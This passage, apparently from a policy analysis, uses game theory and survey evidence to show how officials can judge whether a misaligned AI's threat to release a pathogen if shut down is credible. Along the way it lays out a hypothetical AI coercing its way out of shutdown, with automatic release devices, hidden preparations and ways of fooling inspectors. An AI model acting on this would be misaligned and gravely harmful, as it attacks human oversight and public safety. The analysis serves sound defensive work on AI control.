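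Quek finds such signals in the Cuban Missile Crisis. When President Kennedy announced the blockade in October 1962, he also said that the United States had evacuated the families of its personnel at Guantanamo. Soviet military intelligence then reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, one of three pieces of intelligence that reached Khrushchev just before he wrote to propose a settlement. Both steps would have reduced American losses in a war without making an American victory more likely.

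Quek adds a psychological reason to take these signals seriously: people will take risks to recover what they have lost, so giving something up may itself make a sender more determined. Nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would have the same tendency.

### Does preparing a weapon tie the AI's hands?

Mobilising troops costs a state money and improves its odds in a war. Slantchev argues that the better odds also tie the state's hands, because they make fighting more attractive compared with giving way.

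In his model, one state holds a piece of territory and chooses how heavily to arm. A rival, which alone knows how much it values the territory, then chooses its own level of forces, and each side's chance of winning depends on the balance of forces. In an earlier draft, Slantchev describes a possible outcome in which rivals that value the territory least don't mobilise, those that value it moderately mobilise and attack, and those that value it most mobilise so heavily that the other side gives up without a fight.

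The danger is at intermediate levels of arming, where each side has armed enough to prefer war to surrender but not enough to make the other surrender. The arming they did while uncertain about each other may then lead them to fight even after the uncertainty is gone.

This argument applies less well to a pathogen than to an army. In the earlier model, p is the AI's chance of still running after a release. With p at 0.6 and a cost of 1.5, only an AI that values its operation at more than 2.5 would release. Preparation could lower that threshold to about 1.67, either because the AI has already borne a third of the cost, leaving 1.0, or because it has raised p to 0.9. An AI that values its operation at 2 would back down before either kind of preparation and release after it.

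Against an AI that releases the pathogen, a shutdown succeeds 40% of the time when p is 0.6 but only 10% of the time when p is 0.9. The government therefore has more reason to hold back at the higher value, even if its belief about the AI's resolve is the same. Quek makes this distinction between his reducible costs, which change only the sender's cost of fighting, and Slantchev's mobilisation, which changes the outcome for both sides.

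Preparing the weapon itself may do little of either. It gives the AI the ability to carry out the threat, which matters a great deal, but a pathogen does little to keep a server running, so preparing one hardly changes p. The AI also gives up little of the 1.5 in advance if most of that loss comes from losing the people who maintain its machines. Preparations for living with the consequences, such as arranging to run without human maintenance, do more to tie the AI's hands, and are its equivalent of bomb shelters. An analyst who finds a weapon but no such preparations should raise the estimate of the AI's ability a good deal and the estimate of its resolve much less.

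Preparation may be a hedge rather than a signal. The dissertation *Signaling or Safeguarding* models mobilisation as valuable to a state partly because deterrence might fail, and an AI could prepare in secret for the same reason. If officials discover preparations that the AI tried to conceal, they have better evidence that it isn't bluffing than if it had shown them off, because a bluffer has little reason to make preparations that it expects nobody to see. They would still have to consider whether the AI wanted the preparations to be found.

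Political scientists disagree about how such preparations work between states. Post and Sechser, in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, describe some theories in which visible military moves tie a leader's hands through politics and reputation, and others in which they shift the balance of power. In the master's thesis *Strength in Signals*, Post (2014) compared land, naval and air demonstrations in support of coercive threats. Larger sunk costs made no difference to the outcome, but targets were more likely to comply when the demonstration had a hand-tying element. States choose their signals to suit the crisis, so the comparison can't show cause and effect cleanly, but it gives little support to the idea that spending more is persuasive in itself.

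### How people read costly signals

The theory assumes that the target of a signal works out what it cost and draws the right conclusion. Experiments suggest that people do this unevenly. Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online in December 2017 and told them that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from disputed territory. Each person read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 for very unlikely to 6 for very likely. The average ratings were:

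| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs made the threat more believable, but low ones did no better than none. Fearon had suggested that this could happen because a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender wasn't willing to send a bigger one. The evidence on instalment costs is weaker. Quek writes in the abstract that every mechanism can improve credibility at high cost, but the difference between instalment costs of 0 and 10 was not statistically significant (p = 0.147), and only the difference between 2 and 10 was (p = 0.040). Only reducible costs clearly raised credibility at each step.

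The first column calls for some caution because its four groups gave average ratings ranging from 3.11 to 4.45, even though they all read about a threat that cost nothing and only the wording differed. That gap is larger than the effect of a high sunk cost. The rise for reducible costs is steep partly because it starts low, since at a cost of 10 the rating is almost the same as for tied hands.

Two of these results should worry a government that is judging an AI. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of people who read about a costless threat found it credible. People also gave weight to a small reducible cost, which a bluffer with a lot to gain would accept.

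An earlier set of experiments measured whether people give in to a threat, rather than whether they believe it. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, randomly gave some senders high resolve and let them sink costs before the other side decided whether to give way. Resolved senders were more likely to pay, as the theory predicts, but receivers were about as likely to give way without the payment as with it. When threats were sent without a payment, 51% of receivers gave way in an online version and 56% in a laboratory. The payment was only 2 on the ten-point scale, which the later ratings suggest is too small to make a difference. In the game's equilibrium, though, only resolved senders would pay it, so receivers were ignoring information they could have used.

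Politicians may respond better. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment with decision makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved they thought a sender was, as they did for the public. But the decision makers differed considerably in how much credit they gave the signals, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. A government therefore can't solve the problem just by leaving the judgement to its most experienced people.

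Prior beliefs can also affect how costly a signal seems. *Price of Peace*, a study of American attitudes to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, argues that people accept signals that fit their existing beliefs and dismiss those that don't. Officials who think of AI as a harmless tool might see a deleted archive as a malfunction, while those who fear it might see proof of resolve. As a precaution, several analysts with different views could separately estimate how much the AI gave up and how much a bluffer would have given up, before any of them says whether the threat is real.

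## Checking whether the AI has bound itself to carry out the threat

Voters can make it hard for a politician to back down from a public ultimatum. An AI may have no voters, but it could claim to be bound more tightly by software that will release the pathogen automatically if officials shut the AI down. The hypothetical case has so far assumed that the AI can still choose whether to release the pathogen once the shutdown has begun. If the claim is true, the AI no longer has that choice, so it is just as dangerous even if it would prefer to back down.

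Software of this kind would be a commitment device, an arrangement that removes or penalises a sender's option to back down. Let d be the officials' estimate of the chance that the AI has such a device and that it works. They still put the chance of a usable weapon at 50%, and the chance that an AI free to choose would release it at 20%. The chance that a shutdown leads to a release is then

0.5 × [d + (1 − d) × 0.2]

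This comes to 10% if officials are sure there is no device, 14% if d is 10%, 30% if d is 50%, and 50% if they are sure there is one. Merely claiming that a device exists is cheap talk, so officials need some other way to estimate d.

### Giving up the power to retreat

Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". If an opponent knows that you can retreat and expects you to, being able to retreat is a weakness. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

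A reputation for recklessness can also make a threat believable. Schelling observes that seeming fully rational and in control of oneself does not always help, and he cites Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. One of Conrad's anarchists carries explosives that he says he will set off if the police try to arrest him, and the police leave him alone because they believe he would do it. But he could still change his mind, whereas a commitment device is supposed to work even against an opponent who thinks the sender is perfectly sane.

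Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme case of binding oneself to a threat in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. His imagined "doomsday machine" was a computer connected to a device that could kill everyone on Earth, programmed to set it off if a few nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Kahn granted that the machine would be frightening and hard to doubt, as a deterrent should be, but he rejected it because a single failure would kill far too many people and nobody could stop the machine.

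No state is known to have built one. The closest was the Soviet system known as Dead Hand, which Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe as semi-automatic. Once someone switched it on, it used sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and then checked whether it could still reach the Soviet leadership. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, who made the final decision.

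A sender can also threaten a risk of disaster rather than a certainty. In a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". An article on History News Network illustrates the idea with two people tied together at the edge of a cliff, with a prize for the one who holds out longer. Neither can believably threaten to jump, but either can dance closer to the edge, and the other must decide how much risk of an accident to accept.

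The earlier model shows why this matters for a pathogen. Suppose a release would mean a loss of 20 for the government, eight times the most that a shutdown could be worth to it. If a shutdown leads to a release with probability q, even the most eager government expects to gain only 2.5 × (1 − 0.6q) − 20q from a shutdown. That reaches zero when q is about 12%, so a 12% risk would deter every government in the model. The weak type of AI loses 1.02 by releasing, so a 12% risk gives it an expected loss of only about 0.12 if the government goes ahead. If the government holds back, the AI keeps something worth 0.8, so it would gain on average even if the government held back only 13% of the time.

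An AI that would never choose to release a pathogen might therefore accept a small risk of releasing one. But the AI must be unable to control that risk. If it could still intervene after the shutdown began, the weak type would reduce the risk to zero, and officials who knew this would ignore the threat.

Whether the device makes a release certain or only possible, it has to pass the same three tests:

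- The government can see that the device exists and works.
- The AI cannot undo it.
- The AI had it in place, and the government knew about it, before the government made its choice.

### How people respond to automatic threats

Three survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz provide the best evidence that automation makes a threat more believable. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin kept control of the decision to launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO attack.

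| Sample | Design | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | Each person read one version | 12.3 percentage points higher for the automatic threat | Lower for the automatic threat, with 20% strongly opposed to defying it, against 10.9% |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Each person read one version, without a line stressing who or what would make the final decision | Higher for the automatic threat | Lower, but the difference was not statistically significant |
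| 117 British members of parliament, October 2024 | Each person read both versions, in random order | About 39% for both | About 9 percentage points lower for the automatic threat |

The members of parliament are the closest of the three groups to the officials who would judge an AI's threat. They thought the automatic threat no more likely to end in nuclear use, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, since the technology was new and nobody can reason with a computer, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to the public. In either case, describing a threat as automatic could make officials more willing to concede without changing their estimate of the risk. Officials judging an AI's threat should therefore write down their estimate before they discuss what to do.

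The researchers also told participants most of what officials would need to find out. Every participant who read about the automatic system also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed it was switched on. The results therefore concern a system that people already believe is on. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt about this could weaken the effect, and leave that question to later research.

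Handing the decision to a machine makes Putin's threat more believable partly because people expect a human, but not a computer, to shrink from nuclear war. But if officials already think the misaligned AI has no scruples, handing the decision to another program may add little credibility. It adds more if they think the AI cares about its own future and would back down to protect it.

### Whether the government can see the device

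In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the title character praises a Soviet doomsday machine for its "automated and irrevocable decision-making process". The machine fails to deter anyone because the Soviet government has not yet announced it. A threatening AI would announce its device at once, but it would face another problem, because officials would have to check its claim.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second player sees can wipe out the first player's advantage. Officials can't be certain before an inspection that an AI has bound itself, because they can work out what the AI could do if they were. They would blame the inspection if it found no device, so the AI could skip the binding, avoid the danger that comes with it and still be believed.

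The result depends on ruling out random choices, as van Damme and Hurkens (1997) pointed out in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*. If the first player commits only some of the time, the second player has a reason to heed what it sees, and most of the advantage returns when the noise is small. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, modelled players who learn from experience and found that they often end up at the outcome where the first player has no advantage, although people playing such games in a laboratory have behaved more as van Damme and Hurkens would expect. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, showed that a cost of looking can have the same effect as noise. In many standard games, even a small cost leaves both players with the payoffs they would get if the second player could not look.

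Inspecting an AI's software would be expensive and error-prone. Suppose officials start with d, the probability that a device exists, at 10%. Their inspectors would report a device 90% of the time if there were one and 30% of the time if there were not, because they might misread harmless code or the AI might have written something that only looks like a device. A positive report then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises d to 25% and the chance that a shutdown leads to a release from 14% to 20%. Raising the 90% detection rate would hardly help. Lowering the 30% false positive rate would help much more, but an AI that wants officials to believe in a device has a strong incentive to raise that rate.

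Computer programs could in principle do much better than this. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs able to read each other's code can make commitments that people can't. He used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each is tempted to defect. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives a version in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 0 and leaves the other with −3. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. A player who switched to a different program would face defection and get −2 at best, instead of −1, so neither has a reason to switch, and the pair of programs is called a program equilibrium.

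A program could make a threat in the same way, by harming the other side unless it complied. The early programs stopped cooperating if their code differed even trivially. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews later designs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will too, so their code doesn't have to be identical. It also cites experiments in which agents built on language models could read each other's programs, and some cooperated while others deceived.

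*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the idea to players with private information. In its example, one country does not know whether its rival's army is strong or weak. The rival could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. A sneak attack is worth the risk only if the first country knows which place to hit. So even a strong rival may keep the inspectors out, and if the first country thinks the rival is unlikely enough to be strong, the result is a war that proof could have prevented.

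An AI with a real device might still refuse to show it, because evidence that convinced officials might also show them how to disable the device. As with proof of a weapon, a refusal is therefore only weak evidence that the device doesn't exist.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which a program reveals its secret only to a program that has bound itself not to exploit it. They prove that this can support any feasible outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as it would be if the others set out to punish it. These outcomes include efficient ones but also very lopsided ones, so the ability to make commitments does not by itself protect the weaker side. They present the result as an upper limit on what transparent agents could achieve and say that current systems lack the necessary abilities.

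A government makes decisions through people, so it has no source code for an AI to read. When an AI makes a threat, only the government needs to read the other side's code, but reading it is not enough. A printout shows what a program would do if it ran, but not whether it is running or whether another program will overrule it. In the hypothetical case, officials can reach the AI's servers and examine what is on them, but the AI may say that the device is elsewhere. Officials would again have to judge whether to believe it.

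### Whether the AI could undo it

A resolved AI would release the pathogen even without a device to bind it. The device would change only the behaviour of the weak type, which would also want to switch the device off. Officials should therefore assume that the AI would disable the device if it could, and focus on whether it could.

It is difficult for software to bind itself. Clifton lists the ability to self-modify or create successors among the features of AI that may change how credible commitments are. An AI that can write a rule into its own code can usually remove it, so the rule binds the AI only if something else prevents the removal. Officials would need evidence of that additional constraint.

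People often solve this problem by having a third party enforce the commitment. A court, for example, will hold a company to a contract it has come to regret. But as Clifton notes, the law does not typically let someone who makes a threat arrange to be jailed for failing to carry it out. No court would enforce a promise to start a pandemic, so an AI would need an enforcer outside the law. If that enforcer were another copy of the AI, it would probably also want to call off the release.

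Self-modification could make a threat stronger if the AI changed what it wants, so that it preferred a release to being shut down, instead of adding a rule that it would later want to break. It would then be an AI of the resolved type and would not want to change back. This would be a serious risk for the AI, because its altered version might do things that the original would have hated. Officials would still have to find out whether the change had happened and whether an unaltered copy could reverse it. They would then be judging the AI's resolve, so the evidence belongs in the 20% rather than in d.

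### Whether it came first

Clifton warns of "commitment races", in which AI systems or the people directing them hurry to bind themselves before the other side does. In his version of chicken, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, while each loses 10 if they crash. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit early, for example by throwing out the steering wheel. But a driver who does this after the other already has makes a crash certain, and they also crash if both commit before either notices what the other has done.

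In the hypothetical case, officials intend to shut the AI down but have not yet done so. They can still change their minds, so a device the AI already had in place could affect their decision. If they had already taken an irreversible step, the device could no longer deter them and could only do harm. The government could also commit first. If it had made it impossible for anyone to call off the shutdown, and the AI knew this, even a weak AI with a perfect device would do better to leave the device switched off.

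Clifton thinks transparency can make binding easier to prevent but also more worthwhile. A country that watches its rival closely is likely to notice a doomsday device under construction, and may be able to act in time. But a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out her steering wheel if the other driver can see her do it.

Early warning may lead officials to strike first. Suppose they believe that the AI will have a working device in a month, and that shutting the AI down carries a 10% chance of release now but a 50% chance once the device is finished. Officials who would accept the first risk but not the second have to act within the month. An AI that said its device was nearly ready would therefore give them a reason to shut it down before the device was finished.

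A finished device could also provoke an attack on the AI, because leaving the AI alone would no longer be safe. A device that responds automatically to a shutdown might also respond to a fault that resembles one. If the chance of a false trigger were 2% a month, and the chance that the AI has a usable weapon were still 50%, the chance of an accidental release would be about 11% after one year and 26% after three. Giving in would therefore not end the danger, though officials would have more time to look for the device.

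Participants in Schwartz and Horowitz's first survey seem to have had a similar worry. They put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons by mistake more than 13 percentage points higher when the system was automatic, though the members of parliament showed no significant difference. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident might make a target more likely to back down. That seems right if backing down would end the crisis, but it is less convincing if the device would remain in place for years afterward. An AI that claims to have such a device may therefore frighten some governments into conceding and lead others to look for a way to destroy it.

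### A signalling rule fixed in advance

An AI could also claim a weaker commitment, in which it fixes in advance how it will signal its resolve but remains free to back down. Sawada and colleagues propose this for states. Before a state knows how much it will care about a future dispute, it adopts a rule, visible to the other side, that sets which costly act it will perform if it turns out to be resolved and which if it does not. The state then learns its resolve, acts as the rule requires, and can still choose whether to fight if the other side challenges it.

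The closest existing example Sawada and colleagues give is DEFCON, the American system that ties levels of threat to set military preparations. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara warned that lowering the alert would be a sign to the Soviet Union, even though the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. Sawada and colleagues suggest that states could go further and bind themselves to such rules through law or automated systems.

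The rule greatly reduces the cost of signalling. In the first worked example, a resolved AI had to sink 0.32, because a weak AI would have copied anything less. A weak AI that has to follow a rule can't copy the resolved AI, so the two types only need to act in visibly different ways. The example's smallest costly act, at 0.1, is enough. The rule does not make a release less likely, because the government learns exactly what it would have learned from the costlier signal. At a prior of 20%, the chance of release is still 12%.

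When the sender is more likely than not to be resolved, the best rule reverses the meaning of burning resources. The weak type burns 0.1 and the resolved type burns nothing, so a government that sees the sender burn resources should conclude that the sender would back down. Suppose the chance of resolve is 80%. The average loss is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 if the weak type burns resources, compared with 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if the resolved type does, and 0.8 × 0.32, or about 0.26, without a rule.

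This all requires the government to have seen the rule before the AI acted on it. Suppose an AI performs an act that lowers its payoff by 0.1 and says it was following a rule. If officials think the ordinary rule and the reversed one are equally likely, a resolved AI and a weak one each had a 50% chance of performing the act. The likelihood ratio is 1, so officials can't infer from the act whether the AI is resolved. If there is no rule, a weak AI that performed the act and was believed would gain 0.32 − 0.1 = 0.22, so officials should expect bluffers to perform it.

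The timing also doesn't fit the model, where the state adopts its rule before it knows its own resolve and so has no reason yet to favour one type over the other. An AI that produces a rule in the middle of a crisis probably already knows whether it would release the pathogen, and it can choose whichever rule makes its past behaviour look threatening. If it has done nothing costly, it could say that, under its rule, doing nothing is the sign of a resolved AI. Officials who initially put the chance of resolve at 20% have a particular reason to doubt this, since the reversed rule saves money only when resolve is more likely than not. Even a rule they had seen in advance would be little use if the AI could rewrite it afterwards, and Sawada and colleagues leave such alterable rules to future research.

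## Asking who would punish the AI for backing down

An AI with no commitment device might still have a reason to carry out its threat if somebody would punish it for backing down. A president who publicly threatens war and then does nothing may lose the next election, and a foreign government that knows this has some reason to take the threat seriously. This kind of punishment is called an audience cost, and it is one way of tying a sender's hands.

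An AI does not stand for election, so before officials give its public threat as much weight as a president's, they need to know what audience would punish it for backing down.

### How an audience makes a threat believable

Fearon set out the theory in a 1994 article, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. He modelled a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give up first. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who would rather not fight therefore wants to back down early, so the other side can infer that a leader who is still escalating late in the crisis is more likely to be willing to fight.

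*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) explains that, in Fearon's argument, audience costs affect bargaining in two ways. A leader's willingness to risk the penalty for backing down is evidence that the leader was resolved from the start. The penalty can also lock in a leader who wasn't resolved, because after enough escalation fighting becomes better than retreating. If both sides lock themselves in before either learns how resolved the other is, they may go to war.

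Only the extra penalty for backing down after making a threat counts as an audience cost. Fearon separates the loss of whatever is in dispute, which is the same whether a leader concedes at the start or the end of a crisis, from the losses that the crisis adds. In the hypothetical case, the AI would be shut down if it conceded. This would happen even if it gave in without threatening anybody, so its fear of shutdown is not an audience cost, however strong it is.

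Fearon includes kings, rival ministers, politburos and mass publics among his historical examples of audiences, but he does not spell out what makes a group an audience. *Autocratic Audience Costs* (Weeks, 2008) supplies the conditions. The group must be able and willing to punish the leader. It must think worse of a leader who threatens and then retreats than of one who concedes without a threat. Outsiders must also be able to see that punishment is possible.

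The group also has to know what happened. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that the theory implicitly requires a free press, because without one the public cannot reliably learn how a leader's foreign policy turned out. Weeks thinks insiders in an autocracy would find out anyway.

An analyst can ask whether each possible audience would see the AI's threat and its retreat, would object to the retreat, and could punish the AI. The government also has to be able to check the answers, since an audience it doesn't know about can't affect what the government believes.

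### Evidence from surveys and past disputes

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence, using experiments embedded in public opinion surveys. People disapproved more of leaders who made a threat and backed down than of leaders who had made no threat. This held under a wide range of conditions, and the disapproval grew with the level of escalation.

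A fall in approval may not be enough to make a leader fight. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz did not compare audience costs with the costs of going to war. They ran two large survey experiments on representative samples and measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. The same comparison matters for an AI, because in the earlier model a stake commits a weak AI to releasing the pathogen only if the stake exceeds the 1.02 that the AI would lose by the release.

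Weeks studied real disputes using a dataset of threats and uses of military force between states since 1816. She reasoned that a target should be less likely to respond with military action if it finds the threat credible. For the years 1946 to 1999, she estimated how likely targets were to respond militarily, controlling for factors such as relative power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute.

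| Government making the threat | Estimated chance of a military response |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | About 27% |
| Single-party state | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist ruler | 48% |

Stable democracies had no clear advantage over most autocracies. Weeks argues this is because most autocrats depend on an elite that can remove them and that serves as an audience much as voters do. A personalist ruler, who controls the security services and appoints officials personally, has no such elite to fear.

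The gap between personalist rulers and the rest is useful evidence, but an analyst shouldn't rely on it too heavily. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser argued in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) that the existing datasets were unsuitable for judging whether democracies make more effective threats. In their own dataset of military threats, they found no relationship between a state's type of government and the success of its threats.

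### Doubts about real crises

Snyder and Borghard searched for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. One reason is that leaders avoid threats that would bind them. Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no case of a threat that committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders usually warned of unspecified "grave consequences", which lets a leader say later that the opponent did something slightly different from what the warning covered, or that a boycott was the consequence.

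Publics also seem to care more about whether a policy is good than about whether a leader is consistent. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed a hard line punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few crises where audience costs played a secondary part, the public was hawkish before anyone made a threat, so it is hard to tell whether the leader feared punishment for bluffing or for being soft.

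The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises in a 2012 article and also found no evidence that audience costs played a role in them.

These searches will rarely find a leader punished for bluffing if leaders avoid bluffing because they expect punishment. Eighteen years after Fearon's article, Gartzke and Lupu wrote in *Still Looking for Audience Costs* that nobody had yet made a compelling empirical case for or against his theory.

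Sawada and colleagues (2026) list several findings consistent with audience costs but see weaker evidence that these costs are typically large enough to commit a leader. For fuller assessments, they cite Hiroyuki Hoshiro's review of thirty years of the theory and Shiping Tang's "quasi-meta-analysis" of the case evidence, both also from 2026. If Sawada and colleagues are right, a public threat by an elected leader deserves some extra belief, though often not much. An AI has to be compared with that fairly modest standard.

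### Who could punish an AI

A president who backs down is still in office and has a career to lose. In the hypothetical case, officials switch the AI off if it backs down, and most punishments can't affect it after that. An audience could punish the AI for backing down only by damaging something it cares about that would outlast the shutdown, such as other copies of it or a project that someone else is continuing for it.

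Copies of the AI are the most obvious audience, but they have little reason to punish it for backing down. Weeks gives two reasons why an audience might turn on a leader who backs down. A failed bluff damages the country's credibility, which a new leader might restore, and it suggests that the old leader was incompetent. Neither reason applies well to copies. A government that has caught one copy bluffing will expect the same from the others, so removing that copy wouldn't restore their credibility. The others could also learn most of what the retreat reveals about its competence by examining themselves, and if they share its goals, they would probably have retreated too. They may lose credibility in later dealings, but that is a matter of the AI's reputation rather than punishment by its copies. If different training or work has given the copies different goals, an analyst should treat them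 as separate AI systems.

A separate AI system would be more independent. It might rely on the first AI's threat for protection, for instance if it expects officials to shut it down next, and could retaliate by abandoning work the first AI wanted done. But it might instead prefer that the first AI back down, especially if it runs in data centres that need human staff.

Several AIs that had to act together would also face a coordination problem, which Weeks compares to a stag hunt. In that game, hunters do best by hunting the stag together, but anyone who hunts it alone goes hungry, so each joins only if sure that the others will. AIs that can talk quickly and privately might solve this problem more easily than ministers under surveillance, and that privacy would also hide their arrangement from the government.

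Human accomplices could see the threat, and they might be able to hurt the AI by going to the police or dropping a project it valued. Whether they would object to a retreat depends on why they joined. Those who joined for money can catch the disease too, so most would presumably be relieved if the AI backed down. Tomz expected audience costs to be larger when the public has good reasons to be dovish, but the crises Snyder and Borghard studied don't support this.

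Followers who want the release for its own sake would be angry if the AI backed down. But they would be nearly as angry if it had made no threat and released nothing, so the threat adds little to the pressure on the AI. That pressure existed before the message arrived, so it belongs in the officials' initial estimate of the AI's resolve.

The developer can punish the AI more severely than anyone else, because it can delete or retrain any remaining copies. But it would punish the AI for making the threat, and much more for carrying it out, and might be more lenient if the AI backed down. So any influence the developer has on the AI's choice makes backing down more attractive.

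### The AI as a personalist ruler

The personalist ruler is the closest match for an AI among the leaders Weeks compares. Such a ruler can find and punish critics before they organise. Kim Il Sung, for example, once purged seventeen of the twenty-six members of North Korea's Politburo. Officials who owe such a ruler their positions also expect to lose them if he falls.

Nikita Khrushchev was in a weaker position. He had no police force of his own, and in 1964 his colleagues secured the KGB's support and removed him. Nearly all of them kept their jobs. Western newspapers had reported on his insecurity for years, including criticism at home for withdrawing Soviet missiles from Cuba, so foreign governments could see that he had a domestic audience.

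An AI that recruits and pays its own helpers and controls how they communicate has most of Kim's advantages. It may need helpers even less than he did, if its copies can do the work. It also has no political history for outsiders to study. Foreign governments learned who held power in the Soviet Union and Argentina partly by watching leaders fall, but nobody has watched an AI lose its position for backing down. Weeks found that targets were more likely to resist autocracies that had recently changed regime, where outsiders could not yet tell who answered to whom. Outsiders would have the same difficulty with an AI that had just revealed itself, even if it did have an audience that could punish it.

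A threat can be sincere even when no audience would punish backing down, because a ruler or an AI may be willing to fight for other reasons. Weeks estimates that the targets of personalist rulers still had a 52% chance of not responding with force.

### Creating an audience by going public

An AI with accomplices might reply that it can create an audience. It could publicly tell its followers that it will release the pathogen if officials shut it down, and that they should abandon its cause if it doesn't. This could work in principle, because an audience can be small and hold no elections, as in the Soviet case.

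Officials would first need to know that the followers are real people who make their own decisions, since an AI could write their messages itself. The best evidence would be that they had already deserted the AI, or an earlier leader, for breaking a promise. Officials would also need to find out what the followers could deprive the AI of after a shutdown. If the AI could easily recruit replacements, it would lose very little. If it could keep its followers only by paying them, the payment would itself be a loss, as Weeks notes of rulers who buy off an angry elite.

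A vague threat also makes backing down easier to excuse. An AI that has threatened to respond to "interference" can tell its followers that a partial shutdown didn't count, or that its response will come later. It has fewer excuses if the threat named a trigger and a deadline.

Even a real audience may punish the AI too lightly to make its threats credible. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries. The penalty for breaking such a promise would have to exceed what an aggressive government expected to gain, and they think it may need to be much larger than typical audience costs. They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the United States. They are writing about a state's promises,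 but the penalty must also be large enough to deter an AI from bluffing. If a successful bluff would leave the AI free to keep gaining power, losing a few hundred followers would be a small loss compared with what it could gain.

Publicity may put more pressure on the government than on the AI. Snyder and Borghard, following Schelling, observe that a leader can lose face by declining a public challenge even if the leader never promised to resist it. An elected government might therefore find it harder to give in to a public threat than to a private one, although frightened voters could also push it to concede. Either way, the pressure on the government is not evidence of whether the AI would carry out its threat.

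### How much belief a public threat earns

Every doubt about whether an audience will punish the sender reduces the stake, because an uncertain punishment deters less than a certain one. Suppose, for illustration, that a sender would lose 1, in the units of the earlier model, if its audience punished it. Voters are sure to hear about an elected leader's public retreat. If there is a 75% chance that they object, and an 80% chance that they punish the leader if they do, the expected loss is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. For an AI's followers, the two chances might be 40% and 50%, which gives an expected loss of 0.2.

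A sender can bluff when its stake is small, as the earlier example with a capped stake showed. The table applies the same method to the first worked example, but raises the government's cost of conflict to 1 to allow for a worse weapon. It assumes that the three senders differ only in their audiences and that officials initially see a 20% chance that the sender is resolved.

| Sender of the public threat | Stake | How often a sender that would back down makes the threat | Belief that the sender is resolved, after the threat |
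|---|---|---|---|
| Elected leader | 0.6 | 13% | 65% |
| AI with a doubtful audience | 0.2 | 40% | 38% |
| AI with no audience | 0 | Always | 20% |

The leader's 65% may be too high, because there is little evidence that real audience costs are large. The AI's 20% doesn't depend on that evidence, because without an audience to punish it, a bluffing AI risks no more by announcing a threat publicly than by sending it privately. Officials who hear an AI announce its threat publicly should keep their original estimate until they can identify somebody who would punish it for backing down.

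## Judging whether the AI has a reputation to protect

An AI with no audience to punish it for backing down may still expect a failed bluff to hurt it, because officials who have caught it once will doubt its next threat. The credibility it risks losing in later dealings is its reputation stake, and putting that at risk is another way of tying its hands. This works even if nobody is angry with the AI, as long as the people it bargains with later remember the bluff.

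### What a failed bluff costs later

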